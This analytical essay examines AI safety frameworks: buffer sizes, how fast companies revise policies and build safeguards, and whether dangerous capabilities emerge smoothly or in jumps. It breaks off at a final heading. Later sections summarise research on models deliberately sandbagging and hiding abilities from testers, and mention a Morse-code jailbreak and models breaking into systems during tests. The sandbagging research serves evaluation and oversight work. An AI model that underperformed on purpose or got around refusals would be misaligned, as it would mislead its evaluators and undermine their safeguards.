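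In practice, the two positions are fairly close, because a company with very sensitive tests will often adopt safeguards early, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Anthropic expected there might be "a substantial period" when its models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but it couldn't rule out the risk, and would therefore add safeguards. This can work well if the company can afford the safeguards and already knows which ones to build, but it is much harder if nobody has worked them out yet.

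Even with a perfect measure of capability, a company can't choose the size of its buffer without knowing its response time. Rearranging the formula shows that B must be greater than I × G^R, where R is the response time in years. If a company tests after every 4× increase and effective compute grows 12× a year, it needs a buffer of about 14× to allow six months for a response, and 48× to allow a year. If growth is twice as fast, or 144× a year, the buffer must be 48× for six months and 576× for a year.

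## How long revision and safeguards have taken

A company needs a 14× buffer if it can respond in six months and a 48× buffer if it needs a year. Past revisions and safeguard projects give a rough idea of which response time is more realistic.

### Rewrites and amendments

Anthropic has the best-documented history, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a dated list of changes.

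| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Major rewrite, with more flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Major rewrite, without the commitment to pause |
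| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clearer research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | New wording for the advanced weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Research threshold changed again; new reporting rules |

The first major rewrite came 13 months after the original policy, and the second came 16 months after that. OpenAI has moved at a similar pace. It published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025, and announced another rewrite in August 2026, with 16 months between each step. Google DeepMind was faster, publishing the first three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework about eight months apart, in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025.

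These gaps don't measure how long a rewrite takes, since a company may leave a policy alone because it sees nothing wrong with it. Karnofsky's experience is a better guide. He thought the old rules were distorting safety work, and he had been pushing for version 3 for about a year when it appeared, so he must have started around February 2025. Anthropic amended the policy twice in the following months without fixing the problems he saw. A company could presumably rewrite its rules faster in an emergency, but this rewrite took about a year even with a determined advocate inside the company.

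Small amendments are much quicker. Half of Anthropic's six amendments came within 37 days of the previous version, and the four since February 2026 came an average of just under five weeks apart. But on December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest, almost five months after it took effect.

### Building the safeguards

Anthropic set out its ASL-3 standard in September 2023 and put the safeguards into use 20 months later, in May 2025. In October 2024, seven months before the safeguards were in use, Anthropic was still building the protections against misuse. It planned four layers: controls on who could use a less restricted model, real-time classifiers (AI models that flag dangerous requests and answers), slower checks of past conversations, and a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks.

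For much of those 20 months, Anthropic's models were probably too weak for anyone to feel rushed, so the same project might go faster today. But Anthropic finished on time partly by weakening its security standard. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, it dropped the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to protect the weights from skilled employees with authorized access. Twenty months was therefore not enough to meet the stronger standard that some employees thought they were working toward.

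Security against state-backed hackers is further off still. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly Security Level 4, on a scale developed by the research organization RAND, once AI can dramatically accelerate research. GovAI describes this level as protection against governments stealing a model's weights. Anthropic hasn't promised to reach it alone, but it did promise to fund and complete "moonshot" security projects, which try unusual approaches that may not work. By April 2, 2026, it had chosen and started two.

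In February, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Zinner reported that in November the company declared, based on forecasts, that its research threshold had been met. The moonshot projects were then only about seven months old. Leaders had been right to doubt that they could build security able to withstand state attackers in time, and they had less time than they might have hoped.

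Anthropic has done better with narrower goals. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of outperforming its bug bounty program at finding jailbreaks. It already had a technical approach but only "moderate confidence" that it would work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on October 6, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of schedule. The resulting system automatically attacks Anthropic's safeguards, but staff still have to fix the weaknesses it finds.

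The fastest responses have been repairs and upgrades. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made over the past month. Anthropic was still analyzing the incidents, and an independent review had yet to take place. The company made these changes quickly, but in response to a failure, so they don't show that it was prepared beforehand.

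Even upgrading an existing safeguard can take longer than a company's release schedule allows. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers weren't yet good enough for its next model. The delay gave staff six more weeks to improve them, and Amodei said it could last longer if they hadn't made enough progress by January. Anthropic had been running such classifiers for a year and a half by then, so a safeguard already in use on one model may not be ready for the next.

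Suppose effective compute grows 12× a year and a company tests after every 4× increase. Under the formula from the previous section, if the company waits for a warning before starting a seven-month project, it needs a 17× buffer to be sure of finishing in time. For a 20-month project, it needs about 250×. It needs a much smaller buffer if it starts early and has only a few weeks of work left when the warning comes.

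### Reports and outside reviews

Regular reports limit how out of date the public's information can get. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required each Risk Report to cover every model that was public at the time of publication. Since July 2026, though, a report only has to cover models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said the change would make it easier to be thorough, because staff wouldn't have to add last-minute developments.

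Outside review takes longer. When the policy requires a full review, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. In practice, the wait can be much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5 and assessed models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that those models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

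At 12× annual growth, a delay that long would use up more than 40% of the full lead time a 6× buffer provides. Anthropic may well have heard METR's concerns sooner, so the delay matters more for governments and competitors, who can't respond until they see the warning.

The law sets similar intervals. California's SB-53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to GovAI. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, relies partly on scheduled reviews. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to follow both. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least every 12 months and publish important changes within 30 days of making them.

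Under the EU rules, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It can do so sooner if, for example, further training makes a model much more capable or a serious incident undermines the report's conclusions. It can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. These exceptions avoid unnecessary paperwork, but they make early warning depend on OpenAI noticing that something has changed.

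### Compared with new models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about one model every three months. At that pace, many new models would appear before the slower parts of governance were finished.

| Process | Time | New models at one every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Small amendment in 2026 | About 1 month | Usually none |
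| METR's review, from the date it covered to publication | Almost 4 months | 1 |
| Risk Report | Every 3–6 months | 1–2 |
| Automated system for finding jailbreaks | 7.5 months | 2–3 |
| Annual reassessment of OpenAI's legal framework | Up to 12 months | 4 |
| Major rewrite | 13–16 months | 4–5 |
| ASL-3 safeguards, from first policy to use | 20 months | 6–7 |

OpenAI's releases were just as frequent. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI had already published safety findings, and all six came out under the first version of the framework. OpenAI also said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. These speed up testing, but people still have to agree on new rules and build safeguards.

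Some releases are small steps, and a company doesn't need new rules for each one. Release dates also don't cover models that companies use only internally, so the pace of change may be faster than the table shows.

### Are quicker amendments just looser?

Anthropic's quick amendments are the best evidence that step-by-step revision can keep up with fast progress. A company that notices a threshold is worded wrongly can apparently fix it in about a month. But the four amendments since February 2026 mostly changed definitions, reporting and oversight, and none required a new technical safeguard. Anthropic keeps its plans for new safeguards in the nonbinding Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can update separately.

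A company can also revise its rules quickly by weakening them. It then complies immediately, but its models are just as dangerous as before. Anthropic's exemption for insiders in May 2025 is one example, although the company had a reasonable argument that insiders weren't the main threat.

Anthropic introduced the research threshold in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. In 2025 it had two levels. The lower one applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and it required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this level, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the level. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic did publish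 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports cover some of the same ground.

The July change also made the remaining threshold harder to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), progress had to be twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, it must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI research tools brought it back up to that old pace, it could meet the April threshold but not the July one. Anthropic made the change because it wanted to detect AI progress speeding itself up, which a steady overall pace doesn't show.

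Anthropic then announced in November that it had met the harder version of the threshold. The announcement makes it less likely that Anthropic had changed the wording to avoid admitting to crossing it. But the admission also had fewer consequences by then, because version 3.0 had removed the promise to pause.

Other amendments made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report. Slow revisions can also loosen rules. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite, published 16 months after the original, let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

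Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's policy more than any other revision and was also one of the slowest. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and allow itself to weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI's researchers worried that this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

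They nevertheless became more positive as they studied the rewrite. Anthropic hadn't weakened its existing safeguards, and they doubted that it would ever have kept its promise to pause. They preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure, and they valued the new reports, especially those on models the public can't use. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

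Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

Anthropic's delay in November supports both views. The company held back a model without first amending its policy, because version 3.1 had already made clear that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This was faster than revising the policy would have been, but Anthropic can also decide when the pause ends.

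## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps

Safeguards can take months to build, so it matters whether a dangerous ability develops over a year or appears all at once in a new model. People have argued about which to expect since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next one possible.

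### The slightly worse version

The best-known argument that AI progress will be gradual comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. Before anyone has an AI that can transform the world, someone should have one that is nearly as good, which would already be changing the world a great deal. Christiano therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

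If he is right, a model that is fairly good at helping people make weapons should come before one that is very good at it. A company could then treat the weaker model as a warning.

Yudkowsky thinks some abilities depend on a last missing piece. Humans and chimps share about 95% of their DNA, but chimps have nothing like 95% of human technology. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argues that this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Developers may well build the machine without the last gear first, but it won't tell them much about how powerful the complete machine will be.

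Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to develop technology, so many easy improvements were left to find. AI developers are working hard to make their models useful and have already found many of the easy improvements. This is a good reason to expect smooth progress in things customers pay for, such as coding, but a weaker reason to expect it in a dangerous ability that no developer is trying to improve. For example, a model might become much better at deceiving its testers as a side effect of training for something else.

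Some people on Yudkowsky's side add that a worse version of a technology can exist without anyone paying attention to it. Early cars were around for years while most people kept using horses, until cars became good enough to replace horses. This is a bigger problem for governments than for developers, who can test a crude early version even if the public ignores it.

Data on world output haven't settled the dispute. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had not had large effects on GDP by October 2026, so takeoff has hardly begun by Christiano's measure, which is based on world output.

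### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. For each jump, the researchers worked out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), they reported ten jumps that were each clearly equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five equal to between ten and a hundred years. One of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, before which a message could cross the ocean only as fast as a ship.

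Large jumps do happen, but the study can't show how common they are. The researchers were looking for jumps and offered bounties to people who suggested them, so their 37 trends probably contain more jumps than a random selection would.

AI Impacts counted only jumps much larger than the smallest that would matter for a safety framework. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a 6× safety buffer covers less than nine months of progress. A jump equal to one year of progress could therefore take a company from below its warning threshold to past the dangerous level, and AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it. Jumps of that size are presumably much more common than jumps equal to a century of progress.

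### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

In 2022, language models seemed to provide direct evidence of jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

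A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases involved just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they measured how far GPT-3's arithmetic answers were from the right ones, the improvement looked smooth. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

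Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, and failing any one of them ruins it. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the task with probability p^20. Now suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Model | Success per step | Success on the whole task | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| B | 80% | 1.2% | 11% |
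| C | 90% | 12% | 73% |
| D | 95% | 36% | 99% |
| E | 97.5% | 60% | Over 99.9% |

Success per step rises smoothly, but a tester who counts only completed tasks would see almost no successes from models A and B, and then a rise from about 1% to 36% within two models.

Schaeffer's result suggests that the underlying skill improves gradually, but danger can still rise suddenly if a harmful task requires every step to work. Someone trying to make a pathogen, for example, may produce nothing dangerous if they get only 19 out of 20 steps right. For such tasks, all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure the harm.

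The result is more useful for designing tests. A company that measures each step separately can see at model B that a few more improvements would make the whole task feasible. Counting at least one success in ten tries as a pass also helps, and Anthropic's 2023 policy did this for its autonomy tasks. In the example, model C would probably pass such a test even though it fails 88% of the time.

These methods work less well if one step is much harder than the others. A model might succeed 99% of the time on 19 steps and never on the last. Its average across the steps would be about 94%, even though it always fails the whole task. If the next model learns the last step as well as the others, success on the whole task goes from zero to 82%. This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's last gear.

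Even the table's gradual improvement assumes people use each model the same way. If someone using model B can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, success per step rises from 80% to 96%, and the same model's success on the whole task rises from 1.2% to 44%.

### What the trends show

METR's time-horizon series is the most widely cited record of whether AI progress is smooth. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance on a task that would take a capable newcomer two hours, not that it can work alone for two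 hours.

METR (2026) updated the series in January, using 228 tasks. The horizon was less than four minutes for an early version of GPT-4 from 2023 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress had sped up, but without an obvious leap.

The absence of a leap in 2025 is stronger evidence for continuity because there had been good reason to expect one. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought this might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. The best model's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large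 jumps along the way.

The pace is also more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A smooth line on METR's time-horizon chart doesn't necessarily mean steady gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore multiply a model's horizon by ten at the short end. Another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, is much harder.

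The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR used it in estimating that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, a change Mowshowitz dates to October 2025. This, too, is faster growth rather than a jump in capabilities.

By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so few tasks could still distinguish between them. METR (2026) found in March that results had become more sensitive to how researchers analyzed them. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

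METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

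### Smooth averages and uneven skills

A smooth average can hide many jumps. An index might track 50 skills, each of which goes from 0 to 100 overnight on a different date. If the dates are evenly spread, the average rises two points at a time and looks almost like a straight line. Someone could extend that line accurately for years without knowing which skill would come next. If only one of the 50 is dangerous, the average gives hardly any warning of it.

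Real skills aren't this extreme, but METR's results for GPT-5 show a milder form of the same pattern. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes describes the whole group reasonably well but is a poor guide to any one task. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work.

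FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult math problems, shows how uneven progress on one skill can be. In figures from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it. The score then took all of 2025 to reach 40.7%. Nine months later, according to Todd, it was 94%. Percentages near 0 and 100 are hard to compare, but the odds of a correct answer rose just as unevenly, by about 15-fold with o3, twofold during 2025, and 23-fold in the next nine months.

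Cybersecurity is closer to the dangers that frameworks cover, and people who predicted AI progress well in general still underestimated it there. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median prediction was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Other evidence suggests that the averages overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from the Epoch index with figures from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard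 Epoch sets for employees.

This is somewhat reassuring about dangers that involve long, messy projects, such as running a weapons program, but less so about hacking. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can often check whether an attack on software succeeded. A model could therefore become dangerous at hacking while it is still unreliable at office work.

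### Surprises that weren't jumps

CeSIA suggested thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise, but forecasters can also be surprised because they misread a smooth trend. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score passed his 2026 prediction before the end of 2025 and had nearly reached his 2030 prediction by September 2026. The survey of forecasts for 2025 had predicted 40% by the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. The later burst of progress explains part of Todd's error, but his forecast was already too low before it happened.

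He gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow, neither of which involves a jump in AI capabilities. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on an exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revises a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, had a horizon of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 196 days, the expected horizon would have been about six and a half hours, and with 89 days, about nine. The margin of error ran from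 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with either trend. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, a large revision that didn't require a break in the trend.

The surprise in mathematics was much larger. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, so he was partly wrong about which abilities go together. That kind of mistake is worrying for safety frameworks, because companies also have to guess which harmless test results imply a dangerous skill.

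Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described unusually fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

A company can correct a bad forecast by testing often and updating its expectations, but this won't help much if the capability jumps. Until the company corrects it, a bad forecast can do as much damage as a jump. A company that expected to reach a threshold in 2030 but reaches it in 2026 won't have the safeguards ready, even if progress was smooth.

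### How much warning a smooth trend gives

A smooth trend helps a company roughly estimate how much more capable its next model will be overall, and so decide how often to test and when to start expensive safeguards. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that the pace of improvement is fairly reliable for this purpose.

But a company also needs to know how capable its model is now. If its estimate of the model's time horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, and horizons double every 89 days, the warning could come three and a half months late. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers almost 11 months of progress at that pace. That is longer than the lead time from a 6× buffer when effective compute grows 12× a year. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but the comparison suggests that even if progress were perfectly smooth, a model could pass through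 the whole buffer before anyone could say with confidence that it had entered it.

Companies can reduce this problem by preparing harder tests before the current ones become too easy, and by testing each step of a dangerous task separately. This would give them more warning when a model improves gradually at every step. But a model that lacks one essential step can do well on all the others and still be harmless, so the company has to decide whether to pay for safeguards before it has seen the model do anything dangerous.

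## Sudden gains from getting more out of an existing model

A company could stop training new models and still face a jump in capability, because someone might find a better way to use a model it has already released. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone else could get it to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, describes a report of what a model can't do as "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if the testers don't say how they used the model.

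### Gains measured in training compute

Improvements to an existing model are hard to compare when they raise scores on different tests. A better prompt might raise a math score, for example, while a web browser raises a score on factual questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. The paper estimated how much more training compute the same kind of model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. If it would need five times as much, the gain is 5.

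The paper uses published results rather than new experiments. In one of these results, researchers had fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on math, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so learning to use tools was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques studied were worth more than a 5-fold increase, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase.

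| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent software that searches for solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
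| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in math | About 10% | Unchanged |

These estimates are old and rough. Each comes from a single paper, whose authors may have chosen a benchmark that made their technique look good. Some of the larger models in the comparisons were also poorly trained, which exaggerates the gain. Gains also vary widely between tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at that task, but none on many other language benchmarks. A gain of 5 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model equivalent overall to one trained with five times the compute, although a narrow gain could be enough to create a risk if it is in a dangerous skill.

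### Which gains a test would catch

Testers can only try prompts that someone has already thought of. Davidson and colleagues could list prompting methods that researchers had already improved several times. Some newly discovered prompts get past a model's refusals without adding to its abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that explained how to build bombs if users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. OpenAI's tests on models that rarely refuse could reveal an ability like this without anyone trying Morse code.

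Evaluators can test a model with ordinary tools, such as a web browser, but specialized equipment is harder to anticipate. By 2023, scientists had connected an AI research agent to robotic hardware for synthesizing chemicals. Testing in a chat window would have revealed little about what the agent could do with that hardware.

If testers use the best available agent software, or scaffolding, they will catch most of what it adds at the time, but programmers will keep improving it after the test. Davidson and colleagues often couldn't calculate how much extra training would match the gain from scaffolding, because no amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web.

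Anthropic's first policy counted a model as dangerous if the best techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, could bring out a dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. Testers can check this by fine-tuning the model themselves, although an attacker may have better data. The 1% limit would also have excluded one of the largest gains in the table, which came from fine-tuning on science papers and used about 10% of the original training compute.

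### More computation and more copies

The best recent measurements concern how much computation a model can use on each task. Testers usually limit this by capping the number of tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied these limits in hacking tests with the security company Irregular. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about a further 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. A run with the larger budget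 cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI had previously found that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, models would take about 13 months to make the sevenfold gain that came from raising the budget alone.

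Testing with the small budget also understated the speed of progress. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so the past year's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A company that always tests with the same small budget could therefore underestimate both how capable its model is and how soon the next one will be dangerous.

Extra computation doesn't help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with far larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten runs per task. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering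 test, and HealthBench, a medical one, the gain was only about 0.3 points. Software tests already allow large budgets, and on HealthBench the models stopped improving well before they reached the usual limit.

Models also did better on some tests when they could find out whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised their scores by 25 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was correct, and by nine when they didn't. A hacker can often see immediately whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen may have to wait for a laboratory result. Extra computation therefore probably increases the risk from hacking more than the risk from biological weapons.

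A test before release can catch most of these gains if the company pays for long runs. Reliable results need many tasks and several attempts at each, so the total cost can be high even at $10 a run. But on AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues looked at were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even runs that long didn't reveal everything the models could do. As computation gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford longer runs than the original testers could.

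Someone can also use the computation to run many copies of a model. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 25 independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. A company can work this out from an ordinary test, as long as it runs enough attempts to detect the 5% success rate. Many short attempts won't help with a task that needs one long run, though. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

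Copies of a model that divide up a project are much harder to test. In 2023 Anthropic warned that the abilities of many models working together could be hard to predict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety tests in chemistry and biology still generally examine one tool at a time, so they reveal less about projects that combine several AI systems. A test before release would probably miss most of the gain from copies working together.

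### Recovering abilities that testers know are there

When testers fail to find an ability, they usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or they missed it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

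Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, fine-tuning recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the researchers used. Rewarding the model for good answers could recover most of the rest, if the initial examples were decent and the researchers could recognize a good answer.

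This is reassuring about abilities that people can demonstrate, but less so about the highest capability thresholds, which concern things that few or no people can do. If nobody can design a certain kind of weapon, testers can't give the model a good example of such a design.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. After up to 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

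Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding an ability. The testers still struggled to tell which models had been holding back, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. This matters less for a safety framework, because a company mainly needs to know what its model can do, and it can find out by training the model on the task and testing it again. But the demonstration has to be of the task being tested, because demonstrations of other tasks didn't work.

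Hidden abilities may also be harder to elicit from real models than from these artificial ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a test model's hidden abilities are easy to elicit, success may only show that the test model was weak, and is little evidence about more capable future models.

### What a later gain does to the buffer

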